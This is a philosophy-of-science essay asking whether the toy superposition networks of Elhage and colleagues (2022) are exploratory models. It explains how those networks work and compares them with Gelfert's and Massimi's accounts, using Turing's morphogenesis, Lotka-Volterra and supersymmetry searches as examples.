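# Toy superposition models as exploratory models: what concepts they supplied and what they cannot show

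## What are the toy superposition networks, and what did their authors say they were for?

A toy superposition network is a very small artificial neural network that can store more separate pieces of information than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard University, trained these networks on invented data in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out when this kind of storage happens and what it looks like. The work is part of interpretability research, in which researchers use a trained network's internal numbers to work out what it computes and how. The smallest of the toy networks have a single hidden dimension, and none performs a task that a user would want done. Researchers still work with them four years later, which raises the question of what sort of scientific model they are and what anyone can learn from them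 about larger networks.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which are passed to the next layer. A neuron is one position in this output list, so a layer with 500 neurons produces 500 activations for every input. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error.

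The same 500 numbers also define a point in a 500-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of the third neuron to one part of the seventh. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the deliberately speculative claim that features are the basic units of a neural network and that they correspond to directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head. Sometimes a feature's direction runs along an axis, and then a single neuron responds only to that feature.

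Often, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied neuron by neuron, one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked that it was not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share; it responds to whiskers and eyes in one case and to shiny bodywork in another. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make a network much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can examine separately.

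One case in the same network suggested a reason for the mixing. A neuron in one of the middle layers detects cars, by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron. Its weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else and then mixed them up again, inability to tell cars from dogs could not be the explanation. They suggested economy instead: cars and dogs seldom appear together, so a later layer can still tell which of the two is present, and the network saves a neuron. (The word has an earlier history. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several senses might be a superposition of the vectors for each sense.)

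Two facts from mathematics made the suggestion plausible. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. And work in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter summary if most of the numbers in the list are zero.

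Polysemantic neurons do not prove that InceptionV1 stores more features than it has neurons. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explainer written by a reader of the 2022 paper, describes them as only suggestive evidence, and a small example shows why. A layer with two neurons can store two features along the two diagonals. Both neurons then respond to both features, but nothing is in superposition because the two directions are at right angles. To distinguish this case from superposition, a researcher would have to check whether there are more features than neurons, but nobody has an independent list of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves.

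### The data, the network and the loss

The input to a toy network is a vector x of n numbers, and each number xᵢ is defined to be one feature. Elhage and colleagues asked readers to imagine a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The vector x lists the activations of those neurons, and the toy network has to compress it into fewer dimensions. This matches the definition of a feature they relied on after considering two others, which is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular and advised against settling on any definition too early.

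Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, a weight that says how much errors on it count. These choices encode three beliefs about real features, which Elhage and colleagues set out openly:

- Real features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.
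- There are far more features worth representing than there are neurons.
- Features differ in usefulness. A detector for floppy ears matters a great deal to a classifier that has to tell breeds of dog apart, and some other detector may hardly matter at all.

The basic runs also assume, for convenience, that all features have the same sparsity and occur independently of one another, although some later runs relax both conditions. The authors describe the even spread of feature values between 0 and 1 as arbitrary. More importantly, the three main beliefs are judgements about what real features are probably like. Nobody had measured the sparsity or importance of the features in a large network, and the paper lists estimating these quantities among the open questions at its end.

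The first of the network's two steps compresses the input x into a hidden vector h = Wx, where W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and m is smaller than n. Column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. If only features 2 and 5 are active, h is x₂W₂ + x₅W₅.

The second step is the readout, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which is meant to recover the original list. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads feature i by measuring how far h points along that feature's direction. Reusing W makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. It also roughly undoes the first step, since Wᵀ would undo W exactly if all the columns had length one and were at right angles to each other. With more columns than dimensions, they cannot all meet this condition, but they can come close. The constants b are called biases. For a feature that the network does not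 store, the bias supplies the feature's average value as a best guess. For stored features, a slightly negative bias pushes small false signals below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and two hidden dimensions the whole network has ten weights and five biases, fifteen adjustable numbers in all.

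For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is the same network without the final ReLU. Earlier theory had already shown that a linear model gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, much like principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which data vary most. Sparsity doesn't change this. Without a ReLU to filter the readout, any overlap between two stored features (interference, in the paper's vocabulary) adds more error than storing the extra feature removes. The linear model therefore serves as a control. If the network with the ReLU stores more than m features, the ReLU must be what makes it possible.

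### Five features in two dimensions

The paper opens with five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the data are dense, so that every feature is active in every input, the network behaves like the linear model. It stores the two most important features at right angles and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out only the least important one. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

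A pair of opposite features shows why sparsity matters. Suppose that feature A points one way along a line, feature B points the other way, and only A is active, with the value 0.6. The hidden number is then 0.6. The readout for A gives 0.6, and the readout for B gives −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Both outputs are correct, so one dimension has served two features without any error. If B is also active, with the value 0.5, the two nearly cancel and the hidden number is 0.1. The readout then gives 0.1 for A and 0 for B, so the network has lost most of A and all of B. The arrangement works well only if A and B rarely occur together. In dense data they always occur together, but at 80% sparsity they do so in 4% of inputs, and at 90% in 1%.

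To check that the result did not depend on having only five features, Elhage and colleagues tested 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. For each feature, they measured the length of its column in W, which is close to one if the network stores the feature and close to zero if it does not, and how much other features' directions overlap with its own. The linear model stored the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, but stored more features as sparsity rose. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions until sparsity was higher. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result.

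Two later variants in the paper bring the toy closer to an ordinary network. One applies a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. The other has to compute the absolute value of each feature instead of copying its input. In both, it makes sense to inspect neurons one at a time, and some neurons respond to a single feature while others are polysemantic, depending on the sparsity of the data.

### What the authors claimed

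Philosophers of science call the part or aspect of the world that a model represents its "target system" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Representation*). A scale model of a harbour has the harbour as its target, and an engineer studies waves in the model to learn about waves in the harbour. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes one thing represent another, but it is enough to start with the everyday idea that someone uses the model in place of the target and draws conclusions about the target from it.

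The target of a toy superposition network is less obvious. It might be InceptionV1, large language models, or trained networks in general. Unlike a tank of water used to model a harbour, which is not itself a harbour, a toy network is a neural network, so some conclusions about neural networks follow from it even if it doesn't represent anything else.

The paper's main claim is of this second sort. Elhage and colleagues describe their chief contribution as a "direct demonstration" that superposition occurs in artificial neural networks, given a fairly natural setup. In a later revision they added that sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" about the network, and more than a useful way of describing it after the fact. The claim is secure because the experimenters put the features in by hand and can read off from W how each one is represented. It is also modest, since it shows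 only that ordinary training can produce superposition. What it suggests about networks in practical use depends on how natural the setup is, and therefore on those three beliefs about real features.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls its networks "useful proxies" for studying the superposition suspected in real networks. The paper supports this by comparing the toy networks' predictions with what researchers had already seen, and finds that they agree. Polysemantic neurons form alongside clean ones in the toy network that computes absolute values, as they do in many real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which would be expected from the toy results if features in deeper layers are rarer. Neurons in an early layer of transformer language models (the type behind today's chatbots) are extremely polysemantic, which would follow if they separate rare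 readings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German.

This is weaker support than it may seem. The first two observations prompted the study, and the model was built to produce them, so producing them is little evidence in its favor. The other two support the model only with an extra assumption about how sparse the features in those layers are, and the authors say this sparsity still has to be estimated.

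After listing its key results, "Toy Models of Superposition" says that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Its authors expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the contrast between clean and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link they had found between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network err. They were much less sure about the geometric arrangements, such as the pentagon, and the sudden jumps they saw during training. They say the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may well be partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The paper's open questions include how realistic the networks are and how anyone could tell.

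The authors gave two reasons for doing the work. The practical one is that if researchers could list every feature in a network, they might be able to show that it contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception, and superposition is the obstacle to making such a list. The authors also report that they began with the aim of understanding clean neurons in larger models, then found the toy networks surprisingly interesting in their own right.

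### Replications and later use

Several outside researchers replicated parts of the work, and Elhage and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, reproduced all the plots in the sections on basic results and on sharp transitions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the experiments in the same two sections and solved the smallest case exactly. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported that the results were surprisingly easy to replicate. Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn replicated further parts. According to Elhage and colleagues, these researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the findings. All the replications used toy networks, so they could not show whether anything similar happens in a large network. Sachan also found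 that the map of when a network uses superposition looks quite different if the ReLU is replaced with another activation function, which is a reason for caution.

Other researchers have since used the toy network for different purposes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, because the correct answer is known to be one mechanism for each column of W. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) study the network itself at a much larger size, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active at a time on average. They find that a narrow network leaves some features out, even though all the features are alike, and that above a critical width it represents every one. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the toy as giving insight into a phenomenon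 observed in networks trained on real data, which is a stronger claim than in the 2022 paper, where superposition is described as suspected.

The original toy superposition networks might be better described as mainly exploratory models than as a test bench, an object of study or a stand-in for real networks. The philosophers Axel Gelfert and Michela Massimi use the term for models that open up a subject without a settled theory. On this reading, the networks chiefly gave researchers a set of concepts (privileged basis, interference, feature phase change) rather than a representation of any real system. The reading would be wrong if researchers had those concepts before 2022, or if the networks' main result was a finding about a target system.

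## What makes a scientific model exploratory, on Gelfert's account?

On Axel Gelfert's account, scientists use an exploratory model to begin to understand a subject for which they have no workable theory. Gelfert, a philosopher at the Technical University of Berlin, developed the account in *How to Do Science with Models* (2016). He applied it in *Models in Search of Targets* (2018) to the long history of Alan Turing's model of how patterns form in living things.

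Philosophers have mostly judged a model by how well it represents, predicts or explains a particular phenomenon. Gelfert wants exploration to count as a core function too, so that a model can be valued for opening a line of research even while nobody can identify anything it describes. He does not claim that all modelling is exploratory. *Probing Possibilities* (2019) treats toy models and exploratory models as different types that overlap, so a toy model is not necessarily exploratory. In both types, the modeller stipulates a small world and works out what happens in it.

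### Exploring without a settled theory

Gelfert took the idea of exploration from work on experiments. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently described experiments that scientists perform without a theory to test, while they are still looking for regularities and for the terms in which to state them. Gelfert argues that some modelling is exploratory in the same way. Physicists who model a familiar type of system usually have a body of theory they can use to decide which quantities matter. Exploratory modellers lack that guidance or have reason to doubt it, so "exploratory" means more than "early". They still draw on theory, because they need background knowledge to design a study and make sense of its results.

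The toy superposition networks meet this condition fairly well. Elhage and colleagues could draw on earlier theory about linear models and compressed sensing, but none of it predicted when a network with a ReLU would store extra features or how it would arrange them.

Gelfert's book distinguishes between convergent and divergent exploration. Salis (2017), in *Models and exploratory models*, an essay review of the book, traces the distinction to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Convergent exploration (Berlyne called it "specific") is a response to something novel or unexpected, as when a mathematician tries several ways of completing a proof. Divergent exploration seeks novelty for its own sake and may turn up hypotheses. Gelfert builds his account of models mainly on the convergent sense. The 2022 work on toy models involved both kinds, since it began with the puzzle of polysemantic neurons,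 and the researchers then kept studying the toy networks partly because they found them interesting in their own right.

Gelfert distinguishes exploration from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone reasoning abductively takes the phenomenon for granted, while an explorer may not yet know whether scattered observations amount to one stable phenomenon. Olah and colleagues were reasoning abductively when they suggested superposition to explain what they had seen in InceptionV1. Training networks on invented data to find out whether superposition occurs, and under what conditions, is closer to exploration.

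Gelfert also separates exploration from heuristic appraisal, which means judging how promising a line of research is and whether it deserves more time and money. Scientists make such judgements at every stage of their work. These judgements may lead them to explore, but deciding that a toy model is worth a month's effort is different from working with it.

### Four functions

Gelfert lists four things exploratory models do, roughly from the least to the most ambitious. He says the list is incomplete and that one model can do several at once.

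The least ambitious function of an exploratory model is to serve as a starting point for further inquiry. Early models of road traffic borrowed from the physics of fluids and could not explain various features of human driving. In 1953 the engineer Louis Pipes proposed that traffic is the cumulative effect of each driver's response to the car in front. In his equation, the front car's position is the sum of the following car's position, the front car's length, the gap between the two cars at rest, and a legal distance that depends on speed. The equation is neither fundamental nor complete, but later modellers refined it into many better ones. Gelfert concedes that almost any early sketch could count as a starting point, and he relies on history and context to distinguish informed exploration from guesswork.

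A model can also supply a proof of principle, which may show either that a method works or that a certain cause could have a certain effect. Gelfert's example is the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey:

dx/dt = x(a − αy)

dy/dt = y(βx − b)

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey have a birth rate a, the predators have a death rate b, and α and β give the effect of each population on the other. When predators are few, the prey multiply. The predators then multiply too, until they have eaten so many prey that their own numbers fall and the cycle starts again. The model is a proof of principle for the method because it shows that smooth equations can reproduce these cycles, even though real animals come in whole numbers and their births and deaths happen one at a time.

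The same equations provide potential explanations. Hunting records from the Hudson's Bay area show the numbers of lynx and snowshoe hares rising and crashing in cycles, and Adriatic fishermen's catches show something similar for sharks and their prey. The model shows how the interaction between two species could produce such cycles without any famine or disease. Solving the equations does not establish whether the cycles of lynx and hares actually arise this way.

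Finally, working with a model may lead scientists to reassess its target. When a model does not fit its intended phenomenon, scientists usually repair the model. But in exploratory research, they may have drawn the boundaries of the phenomenon badly, or the model may suit a neighbouring phenomenon better. In extreme cases, which Michela Massimi has studied further, they may not know whether anything in the world fits the model.

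### Turing's patterns

In "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis" (1952), Turing asked how an early embryo, which is roughly spherical and looks much the same from every side, can grow into an animal without that symmetry, such as a horse. He answered that no embryo is perfectly symmetrical to begin with, and that a suitable chemical process could amplify tiny random differences into a stable pattern.

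The process needs two substances, which Turing called morphogens. One of them, the activator, promotes its own production and spreads slowly, so it gathers into peaks. It also promotes the production of the other, the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator and spreads quickly. Close to a peak, the inhibitor prevents other peaks from forming. Farther away it becomes too dilute to do so, and a new peak can grow. The result is a series of peaks at more or less regular distances. If the activator switches on pigment, the animal has stripes or spots. With u for the concentration of the activator and v for that of the inhibitor, the model is:

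∂u/∂t = F(u, v) − dᵤu + DᵤΔu

∂v/∂t = G(u, v) − dᵥv + DᵥΔv

F and G are the production rates, and each depends on both substances. The terms with dᵤ and dᵥ describe decay, and those with Dᵤ and Dᵥ describe diffusion. The inhibitor has to spread faster than the activator, so Dᵥ must be larger than Dᵤ. A single morphogen could at best trigger a pattern that already existed in some other form, such as an uneven distribution of some gene.

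Turing offered this only as "a possible mechanism", and his biological examples gave it little support. He suggested that the number of leaves in a whorl depends on how many peaks fit around a ring of growing tissue. By the same reasoning, flowers of different species should have almost any number of petals within a certain range, but Turing himself noted that five petals are extremely common and seven rather rare. The fruit fly embryo does show wave-like stripes, but from the late 1970s biologists found that several sets of genes form its segments through a far more complicated mechanism than Turing's.

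By then most of them had another model, known as the French flag model, which Lewis Wolpert proposed in 1969. In this model, one edge of a strip of tissue releases a single substance, whose concentration falls steadily towards the other edge. Cells turn blue where the concentration is high, white where it is intermediate and red where it is low. The three bands appear whether the strip is large or small, whereas a Turing process would probably give a larger strip more bands. Experiments on chick limbs seemed to support Wolpert's model, and it required much less mathematics. Developmental biologists came to regard Turing's model as elegant but irrelevant to biology.

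Interest in Turing's model returned in the mid-1990s. By Gelfert's account, Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai used a laser to destroy the pigment cells in a small part of an angelfish's stripe. On the French flag model, the stripe should have grown back. Instead, the stripe below it bent upwards and partly filled the gap, keeping the usual distance between stripes. A suitably adjusted simulation of Turing's model reproduced this behaviour, which a French flag model could not explain. Later work on zebrafish found that their stripes depend on interactions between neighbouring pigment cells, rather than directly on two chemicals that spread at different speeds. These interactions still combine short-range activation with long-range inhibition. Biologists now often use both models together. In the growing limb, for instance, a Turing pattern seems to lay out the row of digits, and a Wolpert gradient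 then makes the digits differ.

Gelfert argues that this history makes little sense if the model was meant to represent real organisms. In that case, biologists in the 1970s would have been right to call it an empirical failure, and its return would be a lucky accident. But if the model was a tool for exploring how patterns could form, a minority could reasonably keep using it while nobody could name an organism that fitted it. His best evidence is that biologists found the real mechanism in zebrafish by working from the original model, even though it is false as a description of zebrafish skin.

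A defender of the representational reading could reply that perhaps the minority believed the model described some organism nobody had yet studied properly, and turned out to be right. The zebrafish makes this reply harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because one can always say that the model represented activation and inhibition in general rather than two particular chemicals. Turing's model is also a single case, and Gelfert chose one that ended well. In 1980, a model that would never apply to a real system would have looked much the same. Gelfert himself says that exploration offers the prospect of later application to real systems but neither requires nor guarantees it.

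### The four functions in the toy networks

Gelfert wrote before the toy superposition networks existed, so applying his account to them extends it. Some of his four functions fit them better than others.

Toy superposition models have served well as a starting point. Elhage and colleagues went on to more elaborate variants, and Guo and colleagues later scaled up the basic network. Gelfert, however, follows the philosopher William Wimsatt in describing a series of models that become more realistic as well as more complex. The scaled-up network is larger but no more realistic. Its features are just as artificial, and making them all equally important is less realistic.

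Toy superposition models fit proof of principle most closely. The main claim of the 2022 paper, that ordinary training can produce superposition, has this form. The networks also show that a method works, since researchers who invent the features can check any claim about how a network stores them. The comparison with the Lotka-Volterra model is awkward in one respect. A toy network is itself a neural network, unlike equations that describe animals, so one could just as well call the demonstration an experimental finding.

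The toy networks also offer a potential explanation of polysemantic neurons. The network that computes absolute values develops such neurons during training, which shows how a large network could develop a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. This explanation is less secure in one respect than the one for lynx and hares, because it works only if the features of real networks are sparse enough, and nobody had measured whether they are. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so other explanations are possible.

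Reassessment of the target is the weakest match. The link to adversarial examples comes closest, because a model of how networks store features turned out to bear on a different, already familiar problem. Another candidate is the researchers' shift in interest from clean neurons in larger models to the toy networks themselves. But a change in what researchers find interesting does not show that they had defined their original target badly. Biologists who used Turing's model could compare it with a fruit fly and an angelfish, and they shifted part of their attention from how embryos take shape to how grown fish repair their skin. Interpretability researchers had no list of a real network's features to compare with their model, so they could hardly find the kind of mismatch that would make them rethink the target.

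### Concepts are not on the list

Supplying concepts is not one of Gelfert's four functions, although it is the main achievement credited to the toy networks when they are read as exploratory models. A model can be a good proof of principle without giving anyone a new concept. So even if the toy networks served all four functions, that would not show whether researchers got the ideas of a privileged basis, interference or a feature phase change from them.

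Gelfert leaves room for such a function. The reviewer in *The Functions of Models* suggests adding highly abstract models that work as thought experiments to his list, and Gelfert and Shech (2018), in *The Exploratory Role of Models and Idealizations*, describe another addition, models that physicists use to explore the structure of a theory. In his paper on Turing, Gelfert remarks in passing, while discussing the ecologist Peter Taylor, that the mathematical study of a model may suggest new terms and classifications. In the book he compares exploratory models to experiments that serve as a "testing ground for new, yet to be stabilized concepts". Salis takes this comparison to mean that exploratory models, too, play a key part in forming new conceptual frameworks.

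The Turing case supports the idea better than these remarks do. Biologists applied Turing's combination of activation nearby and inhibition farther away to the zebrafish, which let them recognise the same process in a network of cells that lacked his two chemicals. This looks like a model supplying a concept, even if Gelfert does not classify it that way.

In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) do list conceptual exploration separately, as one of four senses in which modelling can be exploratory. They mean that a formal model makes researchers spell out assumptions they held only vaguely. This is close to what the exploratory reading requires, but making a vague idea precise is a smaller achievement than supplying a new one. So for each of the three concepts, we have to ask whether researchers already had it before 2022, in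 what form, and what the toy networks added.

### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers of Gelfert's book liked the idea of exploratory models but thought he had left it underdeveloped. One of them, reviewing *How to do science with models* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that a proof of principle is exploratory in the ordinary sense, because someone who sets out to show that a type of model can account for a type of phenomenon has a hypothesis and is trying to corroborate it. The objection applies directly to the toy networks. The researchers suspected superposition before they trained any of them, and they ran a control, as one would in a test.

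Feest and Devezer's argument that a hypothesis can guide exploration offers a reply, though they did not write it as one. A researcher can test how a formal model behaves under some assumption without testing whether the assumption holds in the target, and can still learn what it would imply there. On this view, the 2022 experiments tested a hypothesis about small networks and explored what it might mean for large ones. This is a good reply, but it makes the category very wide, since almost any modelling study explores something in this sense. Feest and Devezer narrow it by stressing that exploratory researchers vary the parameters systematically and do not yet know how far their existing concepts apply. The toy experiments clearly varied parameters systematically, with repeated runs at different levels of sparsity, but it is harder to establish that the researchers did not yet know how far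 their concepts applied.

Salis has the opposite worry, that Gelfert's category is too narrow. In the book, he gives little credit to varying the parameters of a mathematical model because it is too easy, whereas varying the conditions of a laboratory experiment takes skill. Salis sees no reason why difficulty should matter. She points to researchers who describe their study of the salamander's spinal cord as exploratory. They took an established model of the lamprey and looked for the parameters they had to change or add to make it fit a salamander. If easy variation did not count, much of the 2022 paper would hardly qualify as exploratory, since its basic procedure is to raise the sparsity and train again. Salis seems to be right, because Gelfert's own standard in the Turing paper is fruitfulness, and an easy procedure can be fruitful.

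She also recalls an older, broader definition from Steven Bankes's 1993 paper on policy analysis. For Bankes, modelling is exploratory when researchers know too little to build a stand-in for the real system, so they guess at the details and compute how the world would behave if the guesses were correct. This describes the toy superposition networks almost exactly, because the sparsity and importance of their features are such guesses. But the definition does not cover forming concepts, so although it fits the networks best, it gives the least support to the main claim of the exploratory reading.

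In another review that shares the book's title, *How to Do Science with Models*, Knuuttila points out that it is hard to talk about models' functions without treating them as properties of the models themselves. One scientist can use the Lotka-Volterra equations as a proof of principle, while another uses them as a potential or even actual explanation. Gelfert can accept this point, since he says that the functions overlap, but it means that the exploratory reading has to be a claim about what researchers did with the toy networks at a given time. Others later used the networks as a test bench or as an object of study, but those uses are not evidence about what the networks did for interpretability research in 2022.

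Exploratory use may involve representation in another way. Gelfert (2019), in *Cultures of Modelling*, takes up the philosopher Mary Hesse's example of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Balls and gas atoms both collide, but only balls have a colour. Nobody yet knows whether gas atoms share some of the balls' other properties, and Hesse called these properties the neutral analogy. Gelfert locates a model's exploratory element in the neutral analogy. In the toy networks, the pentagon would belong to it, since Elhage and colleagues did not know whether real networks contain such shapes. But anyone who looks for pentagons in a language model is treating the toy network as a representation of that model. The best reply is Gelfert's own view that exploration and representation can coexist in one model. The exploratory reading then amounts only to the claim that representation was the lesser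 use in 2022, and the evidence for that has to come from what researchers took from the toy networks.

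## Which of Massimi's two kinds of exploratory model do the toy networks resemble?

Michela Massimi, a philosopher of science, distinguishes fictional exploratory models from hypothetical ones. The toy superposition networks are closer to the hypothetical kind. The match is incomplete because physicists test their hypothetical models against data and discard many of them, while interpretability researchers in 2022 lacked the measurements to do the same.

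In *Two kinds of exploratory models* (2019), Massimi sorts exploratory models by what scientists know about the target. Scientists who use a fictional model know that its target does not exist. Her example is James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether. A hypothetical model is one whose target may or may not exist as far as anyone yet knows, such as the supersymmetric particles that physicists look for at the Large Hadron Collider. In both cases, she argues, the modeller invites people to imagine or conceive something about the target, and they gain modal knowledge (knowledge of what is possible).

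### Maxwell's ether

Maxwell published his model in 1861 and 1862, when physicists supposed that a medium called the ether carried light waves. Physics World describes the model as a set of rotating elastic cells separated by electrical particles, and reports that Maxwell called it "imaginary". Anyone who uses the model has to picture machinery they do not believe in. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, describes such a fiction as a recombination, in which the modeller takes particular things, such as electrons, and gives them properties they do not have, such as being frictionless wheels.

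Maxwell's imagined machinery had to reproduce what experimenters already knew about electricity and magnetism. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* recounts that he also relied heavily on the vortices to defend a change to Ampère's law, which relates magnetism to electric current. He added a new term for what he called the displacement current. The revised law predicted electromagnetic radiation, which experimenters confirmed in 1887.

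The modal knowledge in this case is that a certain sort of mechanism could produce electromagnetic effects. Massimi cites the ether model as an example of the potential explanations on Gelfert's list, though she calls the possibility "un-natural". Physicists still use Maxwell's equation, but they don't believe in the model's vortices.

### Perspectival models

Massimi had introduced the hypothetical kind a year earlier, under the name "perspectival models", to deal with a problem for scientific realism. Physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus. One treats it as a drop of incompressible fluid, and another as protons and neutrons arranged in concentric shells. If each model correctly describes what the nucleus essentially is, the nucleus has to be both a drop and a set of shells. Treating the models as mere aids to calculation avoids the contradiction, but then they no longer contribute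 to a true account of nature.

Massimi argues that the contradiction depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model represents a target by matching its essential features one to one, and the second is that the matching states of affairs make the model's claims true. She challenges the first by pointing out that a picture of the Forth Bridge on a postage stamp matches the bridge pillar for pillar but is not a scientific model. She challenges the second by asking what could have made it true for eighteenth-century chemists that burning metals release phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. If a fictional state of affairs could make it true, phlogiston would pass the same test as oxygen.

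The bridge example proves less than she needs. It shows that matching is not enough to make something a scientific model, whereas the contradiction arises if scientific models do in fact match their targets, whatever else they do. Her stronger argument is that physicists have a large class of models that they never meant to match anything known to exist. These perspectival models still have a subject, but the subject is a possibility. Massimi says that they have three features:

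- pluralism: scientists use several of them at once;
- partiality: each gives only part of the account;
- complementarity: they do their exploratory work jointly.

Their success depends on how well they map the possibilities and rule some out. If physicists eventually ruled out every possibility, Massimi would still count that as progress.

### How physicists exclude supersymmetric particles

Supersymmetry is a proposed extension of the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. In it, every known particle has a partner that nobody has detected, such as the squark for the quark and the Higgsino for the Higgs boson. To use a model of these partners, a physicist has to conceive of them as having specific masses and decays, without contradicting the data or the accepted theoretical constraints. Massimi calls such a scenario physically conceivable, and she regards it as a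 guide to what is physically possible.

There are far too many scenarios to check them all. The minimal version of supersymmetry has about 120 adjustable parameters. The physicists who run ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, used a reduced version with 19, but even ten values for each would give ten billion billion combinations, so they took a sample. A "model point" assigns a value to all 19 parameters and so describes a complete set of hypothetical particles. By Massimi's account, the physicists selected 310,327 points from a pool of 500 million. They chose at random but required the points to agree with observations such as the mass of the Higgs boson. The points also had to meet theoretical conditions, including that the lightest supersymmetric particle is an electrically neutral one called the neutralino.

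Some of these points were compatible with the results of the collider's first run, and physicists used these to decide where to look in the second. One candidate was a squark with a mass of 800 GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV). As more data came in, they could rule out more points.

A referee asked Massimi whether the points were different models, since they all come from one theory. She replied that they give incompatible descriptions of the same particle. The Higgsino has a mass of 2,800 GeV at one point and 4,000 GeV at another, so at most one of them can be right.

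Massimi's second example, from the CMS detector at the same collider, shows how an exclusion works. CMS physicists used "simplified models" that ignore almost everything except two masses, such as those of the top squark and the neutralino. Each pair of masses is a point on a two-dimensional plot. For each point, the physicists calculated how many extra events the detector should have recorded if the particles had those masses. They based this on the rate at which collisions would produce the particles, the intensity of the beams and the share of events that would pass the selection criteria. They added this number to the count expected from known physics and compared the total with the data. If a signal of that size would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a count as low as the recorded one, they excluded the point at the 95% confidence level.

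Suppose known physics predicts 10 events and the detector records 9. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores uncertainty in the predictions. A pair of masses that would add 10 more events is excluded, because the chance of seeing 9 or fewer events when 20 are expected is only about 0.5%. A pair that would add only 3 remains allowed, because the chance is then about 17%. Repeating this test for every point on the map produces a line with the excluded masses on one side. Other physicists can then use the map to check their own theories without working through any complete supersymmetric model. Massimi counts helping them do this as a second task of perspectival models, besides mapping what is possible.

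Searches for supersymmetric particles have since produced null results. Symmetry's *When the universe answers with silence* describes a period in which null results outnumber discoveries and compares it with the loss of the ether. Craig (2025), in *(A) Theoretical Outlook on SUSY*, told a meeting at CERN that the null results should cause "much soul-searching", though after his own he was still interested in the theory, in a different way. If physicists one day conclude that the particles do not exist, the models of them will move from Massimi's hypothetical kind towards her fictional kind, even though their equations stay the same. Her division therefore depends on what people know at the time, so we should classify the toy networks by what researchers knew in 2022.

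### Is anything in the toy networks a fiction?

The best candidate for a fiction is the larger network that Elhage and colleagues asked readers to imagine behind the toy data, with a neuron for every feature and no interference. Nobody had built such a network, and the argument does not require that anyone could. It gives readers something definite to picture while they think about a different network, much as Maxwell's vortices gave his readers something to picture while they thought about electromagnetism.

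Yet the 2022 paper depends much less on its imagined larger network than Maxwell did on the vortices, which he used to defend a change to a law of physics. Every result in the paper would stand without the larger network, because the training runs need only the numbers in the input. The larger network illustrates what those numbers might correspond to in practice. It is also a much less extreme fiction than the ether. Anyone could train a toy network with five features and five hidden dimensions, which has room to store every feature without interference, but nobody could build the equivalent for InceptionV1 because nobody had a list of its features.

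So the fictional kind fits the interpretation of the data, but not the toy networks themselves, because the networks exist.

### Superposition as a hypothetical target

Massimi says that the entities in a perspectival model are not known to be either actual or fictional. Superposition in trained language models fit this description very well in 2022. The language models existed, as the protons and detectors at CERN do, but researchers only suspected that superposition occurred in the models. They trained toy networks partly to learn what to expect if they were right. Physicists calculate the effects of a squark for much the same reason.

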